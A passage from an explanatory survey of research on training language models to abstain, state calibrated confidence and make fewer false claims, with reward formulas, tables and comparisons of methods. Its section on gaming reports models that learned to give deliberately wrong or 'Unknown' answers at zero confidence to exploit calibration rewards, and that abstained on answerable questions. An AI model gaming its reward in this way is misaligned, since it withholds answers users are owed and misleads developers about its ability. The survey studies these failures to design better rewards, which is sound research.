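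Comparing the two rewards with each other better isolates the effect of the penalty. The three-way model gave 20.1 points fewer wrong answers and 3.7 points fewer right ones than the two-way model. Withholding the same number of the two-way model's answers at random would have removed about 9 points of wrong answers and 14 of right ones, so the abstentions were highly selective.

The three-way model also abstained more often on the hardest questions, as it should. On the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained on 84.5% and gave wrong answers to the other 15.5%. Models that never abstain were wrong on nearly all of these questions, but that follows from how Wei and colleagues picked them, so the three-way model's 24% abstention rate on the full test is a more useful comparison.

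Right answers increased as well as abstentions, even on questions that invite guessing. On CRAG's comparison questions, which name the candidate answers ("Which is larger, A or B?"), wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, while right answers rose from about 50% to 69%.

Of the variations tested, changing the grader matters most. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a rule-based one during training, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. The break-even rule suggests why. It applies to the chance that the grader accepts an answer, and a strict text match rejects many valid answers. If the grader accepts only half of correct answers, an answer that is 70% likely to be right has a 35% chance of earning the point, so abstaining is the better choice. With a lenient grader, the model could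 instead learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, but two other language models put the final wrong-answer rate at 20.2% and 18.2%, close to the original grader's 19.4%.

Wrong answers were also less common when the training signal came from the current model instead of being fixed in advance. In one variant, abstaining earned +1 on any question that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This raised the wrong-answer rate slightly, to 21.9%. Wei and colleagues think the labels went out of date as the model improved, a problem that SFT on presorted questions shares. Direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of answer pairs left wrong answers at 43.7%. Rebuilding the pairs with the updated model lowered them to 29.5% by the third round, but a fourth round raised them to 33.9%.

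Wrong answers fell less in larger models, which made fewer errors to begin with. The three-way reward cut wrong answers from 45.1% to 21.5% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 26.4% to 17.3% in one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, from 58.5% to 57.9%.

### When the penalty cancels out

He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that raising the penalty for wrong answers under GRPO often has no effect, even though the break-even rule implies that it should make the model more cautious.

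Suppose the model samples eight responses to a question, with four right answers, four wrong answers and no abstentions. At a threshold of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. At 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. The advantages are again +1 and −1, so the update is the same even though the penalty is nine times as large.

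The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. If a share ρ of the responses has the higher reward, the advantages are

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower

and neither depends on the threshold. So a group of wrong answers and abstentions favours abstention equally strongly at every threshold, and a group of right answers and abstentions discourages it equally strongly. If all the responses earn the same reward, there is no signal at all.

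The cancellation is even simpler for the rescaled rewards when every response is an answer. These rewards, 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, are the ordinary scores of 1 and 0 minus t. Changing the threshold therefore shifts every reward in the group equally, and subtracting the mean removes the shift before any division.

The threshold has its intended effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with four right answers, three wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is 0.125 at a threshold of 50%, so the abstention scores below average. At 90%, the mean is −2.875 and the abstention scores well above it. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training, while groups with a single outcome came to dominate.

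This also limits methods with a fixed penalty. If a model never abstains in its samples, the three-way reward gives it the same updates as the two-way reward, and there are no abstentions to reinforce. TruthRL probably works partly because its prompt already makes the untrained model abstain sometimes. Raising its penalty from 1 to 9, aiming for a 90% threshold, changes the update only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

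### Teaching one model many thresholds

He and colleagues found the problem while trying to build a model that follows a threshold stated in the prompt, as OpenAI had proposed. They describe an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), which drew a random threshold for each training question, put it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. The model's error rate barely changed with the threshold. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise of training on many thresholds at once, and other researchers suggested that a single model lacked the capacity. He and colleagues reproduced the failure and attribute it to the cancellation.

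Their repair, RLEC, makes three changes.

1. It subtracts the group mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty produces a larger update.
2. It multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)^b, because the raw penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1 and a few groups with high thresholds would otherwise dominate training. A right answer then earns (1 − t)^b and a wrong one −t(1 − t)^(b−1). The expected reward for answering is (1 − t)^(b−1) × (p − t), so the break-even point stays at t.
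3. It raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The early updates depend strongly on the threshold, and the later ones are more stable.

The third change is a compromise, because b = 1 gives the rescaled rewards and the cancellation partly returns. When He and colleagues kept b at 1 throughout, the model abstained about equally often at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%. With b fixed at 0, it behaved differently at each threshold early in training, but its abstention rate swung sharply. Restoring the division by the standard deviation made its behaviour nearly the same at all three thresholds again, and doubling the group size to 16 did not fix ERT.

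The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 reading questions, some with the necessary paragraphs removed. On average over eight tests, raising the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% of questions, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10% and right answers from 55% to 41%. Models trained with ERT or TruthRL hardly reacted to the prompt, although TruthRL's reward gave the model no incentive to do so. RLEC seems to leave overall ability intact, since the model got 57.4% right when told to answer everything, compared with 58.2% after correctness-only training.

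The model therefore learned to be more cautious on request, but its 81% accuracy was still well short of the 90% requested. The shortfall is largest on obscure facts. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of hard factual recall, the average shortfall was 38.1 percentage points after RLEC and 38.9 after correctness-only training. For the 30-billion-parameter version, the shortfalls were only slightly smaller, at 36.8 and 37.2 points. RLEC did increase abstention on this test, but the remaining answers were usually wrong. The shortfall almost disappears when He and colleagues pool all eight tests (1.3 points for the smaller model), largely because the pool contains many questions that the model usually gets right.

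RLEC worked best on hard mathematics. He and colleagues tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems, varying the threshold in steps of one percentage point and sampling over a thousand responses per problem at each step. As the threshold rose from low values, the share of wrong answers dropped quickly while the share of right answers hardly changed. The model may be better at detecting a mistake in a calculation than a false name recalled from memory.

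He and colleagues also compared RLEC with Damani and colleagues' training for stated confidence, withholding every answer whose confidence was below the threshold, t. They scored each right answer 1 − t and each wrong one −t. Over all the test questions, RLEC's average score was lower for the 4-billion-parameter model (0.214 against 0.235) and higher for the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). At equal coverage, the two versions of the larger model had similar selective risk, so RLEC's clearest advantage is that the model can be more cautious when instructed, rather than better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. He and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, so small differences like these are uncertain.

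### Grading errors and abstentions by confidence

A three-way reward gives all wrong answers the same score and all abstentions the same score. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the score within each group. (The team, led from Beihang University, is not the R-Tuning team.) They made the change because Llama3-8B-Instruct gave many of its wrong answers with high confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in the response. It also sometimes abstained on questions that it usually got right when it answered.

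For an answer with confidence c, the reward is

2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns about −1.41, and one given with 30% confidence about −1.05. The reward for abstaining depends on the other responses in the group. From the numbers of right and wrong answers, the method estimates the probability s that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%, starting from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. Abstaining then earns 0.5 × (2s − 1). With one right answer and five wrong ones, s is about 0.94 and the abstention earns 0.44. With five right and one wrong, it loses 0.44.

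These changes also move the break-even point, the probability of being correct at which answering and abstaining have the same expected reward. If the model has 90% confidence in all its answers and gets no reward for abstaining, this point is about 59%, compared with 50% in TruthRL. The abstention reward then raises it to about 77% in the first of those two groups and lowers it to about 40% in the second. Greater caution would therefore be unsurprising even if the model got no better at recognising its errors.

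Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and gave the models five retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. Their published rates imply these average shares of all questions.

| Training | Llama3-8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% / 31% / 36% | 39% / 35% / 25% |
| R-Tuning | 31% / 16% / 53% | 36% / 23% / 41% |
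| Two-way reward | 54% / 46% / 0% | 55% / 45% / 0% |
| TruthRL | 42% / 20% / 37% | 38% / 23% / 39% |
| CalibraRL | 36% / 14% / 50% | 40% / 19% / 41% |

On Llama, CalibraRL gave 6 points fewer wrong answers than TruthRL but also 6 points fewer right ones, so their right-minus-wrong scores were nearly equal (21.8 and 21.9). A larger share of CalibraRL's answers were right only because it answered fewer questions. On Qwen, it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL, and scored 20.9 compared with 15.4. Removing either the confidence term or the adjustable abstention reward lowered CalibraRL's score by less than one point on both models.

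The table also includes another team's test of TruthRL. Wrong answers again fell sharply, but TruthRL gave 12 to 17 points fewer right answers than the two-way reward, a much larger loss than on CRAG. On Qwen, it was barely ahead of R-Tuning. When Zhang and colleagues applied CalibraRL to a model that had already gone through R-Tuning, its right-minus-wrong score was 3 to 5 points lower than when they started from the original model.

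Zhang and colleagues also report that CalibraRL reduced ECE by 30.8%, but they compare it only with the untrained models, so the effect of the confidence term can't be separated from what any three-way reward would have achieved. Each model's ECE also covers only the questions it answered, and the trained models answered fewer.

### Rewarding agreement between samples

An and Xu's semantic confidence reward has no separate penalty for wrong answers. The model always writes an answer and then adds "sure" or "unsure", and An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention. For each training question, the model produces ten such responses. A second, smaller model clusters the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. A response earns the confidence reward if it is marked "sure" and its answer belongs to a cluster of at least five, or if it is marked "unsure" and its cluster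 is smaller.

The rewarded label can therefore differ between two responses to the same question, whereas earlier methods gave the whole question a single uncertainty score. If six of ten samples answer Paris and the other four each give a different city, "sure" is rewarded for Paris and "unsure" for the other cities. The design also reduces the problem of missing abstentions, because a misplaced "sure" can score below a well-placed one even if no response in the group is labelled "unsure".

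However, a model that repeats the same misconception ten times still earns the confidence reward for being sure of it, because that reward depends only on whether its answers agree. An and Xu add a separate reward for matching the reference answer, partly to prevent this.

They trained on ParaRel and used a reliability score out of 100. Like the score for GeoDe, it combines answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones. These are the scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

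| Test set | R-Tuning | Reinforcement learning, one uncertainty score per question | Semantic confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (training dataset) | 79.0 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| TriviaQA | 49.5 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| Natural Questions | 43.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| SciQ | 39.5 | 57.0 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning beat the semantic reward on ParaRel, the dataset that all three methods trained on, but did clearly worse on the other three datasets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern. R-Tuning scored 82.7 on ParaRel and 54.4 on TriviaQA, while the semantic reward scored 76.6 and 81.1. Much of the semantic reward's advantage on the other datasets seems to come from reinforcement learning itself, since the version with one uncertainty score per question also beat R-Tuning there. Judging each answer separately added another 4 to 12 points. On ParaRel, the semantic reward was weaker at abstaining. For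 Llama, it scored 67.1 on that half of the score, compared with 79.6 for R-Tuning, but it scored 5 points higher than R-Tuning on the half for answering known questions.

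## Can models be trained to state confidence that matches their accuracy?

When a model abstains, the user learns only that its chance of being right fell below some threshold, usually one the developer chose. If the model states a probability instead, users can set their own threshold. Someone settling a pub argument may accept an answer at 60% confidence, while a lawyer checking a citation may want 99%. The stated probability is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, and models without special training tend to be badly overconfident.

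### Learning from measured accuracy

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model to write a confidence such as "61%" after its answer to an arithmetic question. Supervised fine-tuning requires a target for each question, but nobody knows a model's true chance of being right on a particular question. Lin and colleagues therefore divided the questions into narrow types, by operation, number of digits and number format, and used GPT-3's measured accuracy on each type as the target for every question of that type. The training set had about 10,000 questions, 100 from each type. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so only the confidence could improve.

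The targets are crude because they ignore differences in difficulty between questions of the same type. If GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong, the target for 10 × 10 is also low, even though GPT-3 can do it.

Training used mostly addition and subtraction. One test set has multiplication, division and related problems, and the other has questions with many valid answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on the multi-answer questions and 21% on the training questions, so a well-calibrated model had to become more confident on unfamiliar material. The calibration error below is similar to ECE but uses groups of equal size. All figures are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

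| Source of the confidence | Many valid answers: Brier / calibration error | Multiply and divide: Brier / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 22.0 / 16.4 | 15.5 / 19.0 |
| Probability of the word "True" after the answer, after fine-tuning | 33.7 / 38.4 | 11.7 / 7.1 |
| Probability of the answer itself, no fine-tuning | 37.4 / 33.7 | 10.4 / 9.4 |
| One fixed confidence for every question | 34.1 / 31.1 | 15.3 / 8.5 |

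Stated confidence was clearly the best of the four methods on questions with many valid answers, though it was still too low. On multiplication and division, it had the worst calibration error of the four, and its Brier score was no better than that from giving the same confidence for every question. Lin and colleagues say it generalised reasonably well to both sets, which seems generous for multiplication and division.

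A small statistical model given only the number of digits, the operator and the number format predicted GPT-3's errors less well than the fine-tuned model did, so the fine-tuned model had learned more than that problems with big numbers are harder. Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the relevant information and mainly needed to learn how to report it. When the model had to choose among five labels instead of giving a number, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" did slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest", so the ordinary meaning of confidence words contributed little.

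### Learning from graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models on a right-or-wrong label for each answer instead of the group averages. They used six open models, the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, and a grader labeled the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the label from the question and the answer. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes, this is correct".

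With yes-or-no targets, the usual SFT objective is a proper scoring rule, so nobody has to estimate the true probabilities first. The drawback is that the confidence comes from a second set of weights, and the model that answers the question doesn't state a number.

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the simpler methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. Kapoor and colleagues also penalised the fine-tuned model for drifting from the original model's predictions, which reduced the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. The average AUROC hardly changed, rising from 70.2% to 71.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the free-text answers. In a check on five MMLU subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from the human estimate by 8.7 points on average, so small differences in ECE on free-text questions are weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

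In two experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, the models seem to have learned partly to recognise hard questions and partly to judge answers, whoever wrote them, rather than to know themselves, as the paper's title suggests. In the first, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original correct/incorrect labels, so the model could learn only which questions tend to be answered wrongly. It still did about as well as a small classifier that used the original model's hidden states, though clearly worse than the model trained on the real answers. In the second, Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right.

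### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can use a proper scoring rule directly as the reward, as Lin and colleagues had already suggested. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, chose the logarithmic score. If the model states confidence q, a right answer earns ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). When the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

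p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = p. The logarithmic score punishes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence costs 4.6 instead of 0.98, and at 100% the penalty would be infinite. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore cap the confidence just short of 0 and 1, then rescale the rewards to lie between −1 and 1.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The model first writes an answer and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward applies only to the rating. Before training, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. They report substantially better calibration after training, including on tasks that the training did not cover.

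Restricting the reward to the rating prevents a model from earning a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Without this restriction, Damani and colleagues trained the whole response on the Brier score alone, using a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions. Its ECE and accuracy both fell to zero.

### Why RLCR's reward still favours right answers

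Damani and colleagues wanted to train answers and confidence together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a point for being right and subtracts the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81.

The average reward follows from the expected Brier score, (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The correctness point is worth p on average, so

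expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. For any answer, the model therefore does best by stating its confidence honestly, which yields p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score lacks this second property. With a point for correctness added, an honest answer earns on average

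p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A certain failure stated at 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so failing on purpose gets a higher expected reward than an honest attempt with an even chance of success. This table gives the expected reward for honest confidence under several rules.

| Reward | Certain to fail | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance | Certain to be right |
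|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Brier score alone | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |

Doubling the Brier penalty breaks RLCR's guarantee, because a deliberately wrong answer then earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of success. If the reward combines correctness with the logarithmic score instead, the break-even chance of success is about 65%.

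Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe from this trick. They consider any pair of rewards, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If honest confidence is optimal, a small increase in p, the chance of being right, changes the expected reward at the rate f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest when p is close to zero. So the test is whether, at near-zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just passes, since both earn 0. The doubled penalty fails because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The logarithmic score also fails because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

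Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the confidence thresholds that OpenAI proposed. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds a threshold t, earning 1 − t if right and losing t if wrong. RLCR's reward is exactly twice the model's average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so RLCR can train a model for every threshold at once without putting one in the prompt.

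RLCR's reward doesn't encourage abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average, while "I don't know" earns at most 0 because the grader marks it wrong. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name with 25% confidence, and the model trained only for correctness gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model's low confidence is a useful warning, but the user still sees a false name unless a program withholds low-confidence answers.

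### RLCR on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, a third with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with none. After answering, the model wrote a short analysis of what could be wrong and then a confidence between 0 and 1. The training left out the division by the standard deviation, a step that He and colleagues later showed can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Damani and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 other questions, all with both relevant paragraphs.

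| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Correctness-only, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Correctness-only, then Brier reward on the analysis and confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
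| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

After correctness-only training, the model stated close to 100% confidence almost every time, so its ECE of 0.37 is its error rate. RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error of about 3 points for each figure.

The separate classifier is a much stronger comparison. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the first model's answers were right, which means training and running two large models. It reached an ECE of 0.07. RLCR's lead is small on the Brier score, at 0.21 against 0.22, and the margins of error overlap. So RLCR's main advantage on this test is that one model does both jobs. (On mathematics, plain RLCR only matched the classifier's ECE.)

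The written analysis accounts for only part of the improvement. The correctness-only model still had an ECE of 0.34 when Damani and colleagues prompted it to analyse its uncertainties in the same way. The RLCR model's ECE rose to 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis, but its responses were less than half as long, which may be a good trade for a developer who cares about cost.

The headline ECE of 0.03 was the best of three models' results, and the other two improved less. On the same test, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after correctness-only training. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

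### Where models gamed the reward

A reward that a model could exploit in theory may still work in practice, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the model happens to try it. Damani and colleagues saw both outcomes when they rewarded correctness plus the logarithmic score. In an artificial task that required guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, the model soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. The model trained with RLCR kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score behaved normally, with 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

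Tan and colleagues then found gaming on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a range of rewards on two math datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA with and without paragraphs removed. These are some of the resulting accuracies.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed, easy | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed, hard | HotpotQA, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
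| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR's reward) | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × logarithmic score | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

The two rewards in the middle that fail the theoretical test destroyed accuracy on DeepMath. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, doubling the Brier penalty eliminated about a sixth of the correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, as would be expected if the reward trained the model to give wrong answers deliberately when it was unlikely to be right. RLCR's reward kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training on every dataset.

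Some of this gaming looks like abstention. Towards the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and these rewards favor giving up when the chance of a correct answer is below a break-even point of 50% or 65%. But nobody chose those thresholds to benefit users, and the model gave up on many questions it could have answered. On the easy HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, the model trained on correctness plus the logarithmic score gave less than a third as many right answers as the model trained on correctness alone.

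Predicting when gaming will occur is harder. The same rewards did little harm on the complete HotpotQA questions. Doubling the Brier penalty did almost no harm on BigMath's hard problems, where the model was right only a third of the time and had a strong incentive to give up. Damani and colleagues' model was also trained with paragraphs removed and did not collapse, but it was more than twice as large. They tested it only on complete questions, so they could have missed a mild tendency to give up on the hardest ones. Tan and colleagues leave the conditions for gaming to future work.

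A small enough weight on the logarithmic score avoids the problem in practice. At a weight of about 0.19 (1/ln 202), failing deliberately raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below roughly 1.3%, and Tan and colleagues saw no gaming at all. But a reward can pass the theoretical test and still train badly, because the theory describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. One such reward gives the stated confidence q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and it left the model with only 33.1% accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems.

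The reward also affects whether a model tends toward overconfidence or underconfidence when training falls short. RLCR penalizes a model equally for stating 70% or 50% confidence when its true accuracy is 60%. Tan and colleagues built rewards that penalize one of these errors more than the other, although honest confidence remains optimal under all of them. The models' average confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction. A developer who considers overconfidence worse could choose a reward that penalizes it more.

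### Calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones

RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA is better than chance but far less impressive than its ECE of 0.03. A model with the same accuracy that gave 62.1% confidence for every answer would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is only about a tenth lower.

The model does better when some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them. On a test with paragraphs removed as in training, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.19, about a quarter lower than a fixed confidence would score. A missing paragraph is probably easier to detect than a misreading.

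Some confidence scores look well calibrated but give almost no information about whether a particular answer is correct. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, much as *Rewarding Doubt* does with the logarithmic score. The ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53. The model's confidence roughly matched its overall accuracy but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. They suspect that the earlier correctness-only training had left a poor starting point. RLCR itself did not do much better on the other two models, OLMo-2 and Qwen3. AUROC was 0.58 for both, and their Brier scores, 0.24 and 0.28 respectively, were no better than the scores from giving every answer the same well-chosen confidence.

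A confidence measure can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers at least as well as RLCR's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' baseline tests on TriviaQA, the agreement between several sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.11, while the untrained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 and an ECE of 0.35. Agreement between samples was therefore a much better indicator of the model's errors than its stated confidence. Kapoor and colleagues also tested their fine-tuning on programming problems, which were absent from its training data. LLaMA-2 7B solved only 3.2% of these problems, and fine-tuning raised its AUROC from 57% to 80% but also raised its ECE from 41% to 46%.

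Of the two faults, poor calibration is much easier to repair. Kapoor and colleagues routinely apply temperature scaling, which makes all the confidence scores more or less extreme by a single factor fitted on graded answers. This can correct much of the general overconfidence, at least on similar questions. It cannot improve AUROC, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

People seem to respond to differences between confidence scores. In a preliminary study by Kapoor and colleagues, 181 participants took a multiple-choice test with answers and confidence scores from Mistral 7B Instruct. Given scores from a fine-tuned estimator, they followed the model more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low. They largely ignored random scores, and scores from an untrained model were of little use to them because most were nearly the same. The scores helped the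 weakest participants most and had a smaller effect on average accuracy.

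## Does training reduce invented facts in long answers?

A one-page biography of a minor scientist may contain thirty claims, of which the model gets only ten right. Declining to write the biography would avoid the false claims but lose the ten true ones. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied an abstention method to Qwen3-8B, and its average score on five long-answer tests, which combines accuracy with detail, fell from 65.6 to 30.2. Researchers therefore check each claim in a long answer separately and try to train models to drop or correct individual claims.

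### Scoring an answer claim by claim

FActScore (2023) is a method for scoring biographies. A program splits the text into atomic facts, which each contain one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. The answer's precision is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects too, and adds steps that clear up vague references and discard irrelevant claims. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that can be verified and searches the web for evidence. Precision equals one minus selective risk when risk is measured over claims instead of answers.

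A model can raise its precision by saying less, so many tests add a recall term. If an answer has T claims, S of them supported, and K is the number of correct claims a good answer should have, then

precision = S / T, recall = min(1, S / K), F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here are four invented versions of the same biography, with K set at 20.

| Version | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@20 |
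|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Without 7 false claims and 1 true one | 12 | 9 | 75% | 0.56 |
| One safe claim | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Original plus 20 true but irrelevant claims | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.86 |

Training should produce answers like the second version. The third has the highest precision and the fourth has the highest F1, but neither would be much use to a reader.

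The scores also depend on the checker. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many claims counted as invented are therefore true, but the search found no evidence for them. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, so precision figures are only comparable within the same experiment.

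### Preferring the model's own better answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten short biographies for each of 355 well-known people, using 296 people for training and 59 for testing. They ranked the samples by an automatic estimate of truthfulness, then used direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to produce the higher-ranked ones. The method needs no human-written answers because the model learns from its own samples.

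The method has had mixed results on other models. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, applied it to biographies of mostly little-known people. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised F1 from 0.23 to 0.24 for Llama3-8B and from 0.14 to 0.20 for Mistral-7B, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.08 for Gemma-2-9B.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to general assistants in *FLAME*, after finding that the usual training can itself add false claims. For Llama-2 70B, FActScore on biographies fell from 44.7 after SFT to 42.3 after preference training. FLAME changes both stages. A classifier picks out the instructions that ask for facts, and SFT then uses the pretrained model's own answers to these instead of human-written ones. The preference stage ranks answers to factual instructions by precision, and answers to other instructions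 by how well they do what the user asked.

FLAME scored 47.9 on biographies, 5.6 points above the usual training. The first stage alone scored 49.5, so the gain came from the choice of SFT targets, and the preference stage reduced it. In a pilot experiment, Lin and colleagues also tried using answers the model had written from retrieved documents as the preferred examples in training. These answers were more accurate, but training on them made the model invent more than it had after SFT. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, in which a model that learns to imitate answers beyond its knowledge learns to make things up.

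FLAME's gain seems real but smaller than published, and the method may make answers less helpful. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the 70B models, FLAME beat the usual training by 2.6 points on biographies. Lin and colleagues had reported that a judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, which would mean no loss of helpfulness, but the figure fell to 37.7% in the retraining. Amatya and colleagues had to replace unreleased reward models and a retired judge, so they could not determine why the results differed.

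Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to express its confidence within the text, so that it can include a doubtful claim with a suitable warning. A reader uses the model's long answer to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and training rewards the model when those forecasts are calibrated. The readers were simulated during training, but human readers' forecasts also became better calibrated. Band and colleagues report accuracy comparable to or better than that of models trained by reinforcement learning for factuality. The benefit carried over to scientific questions and, without further training, to biographies.

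### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

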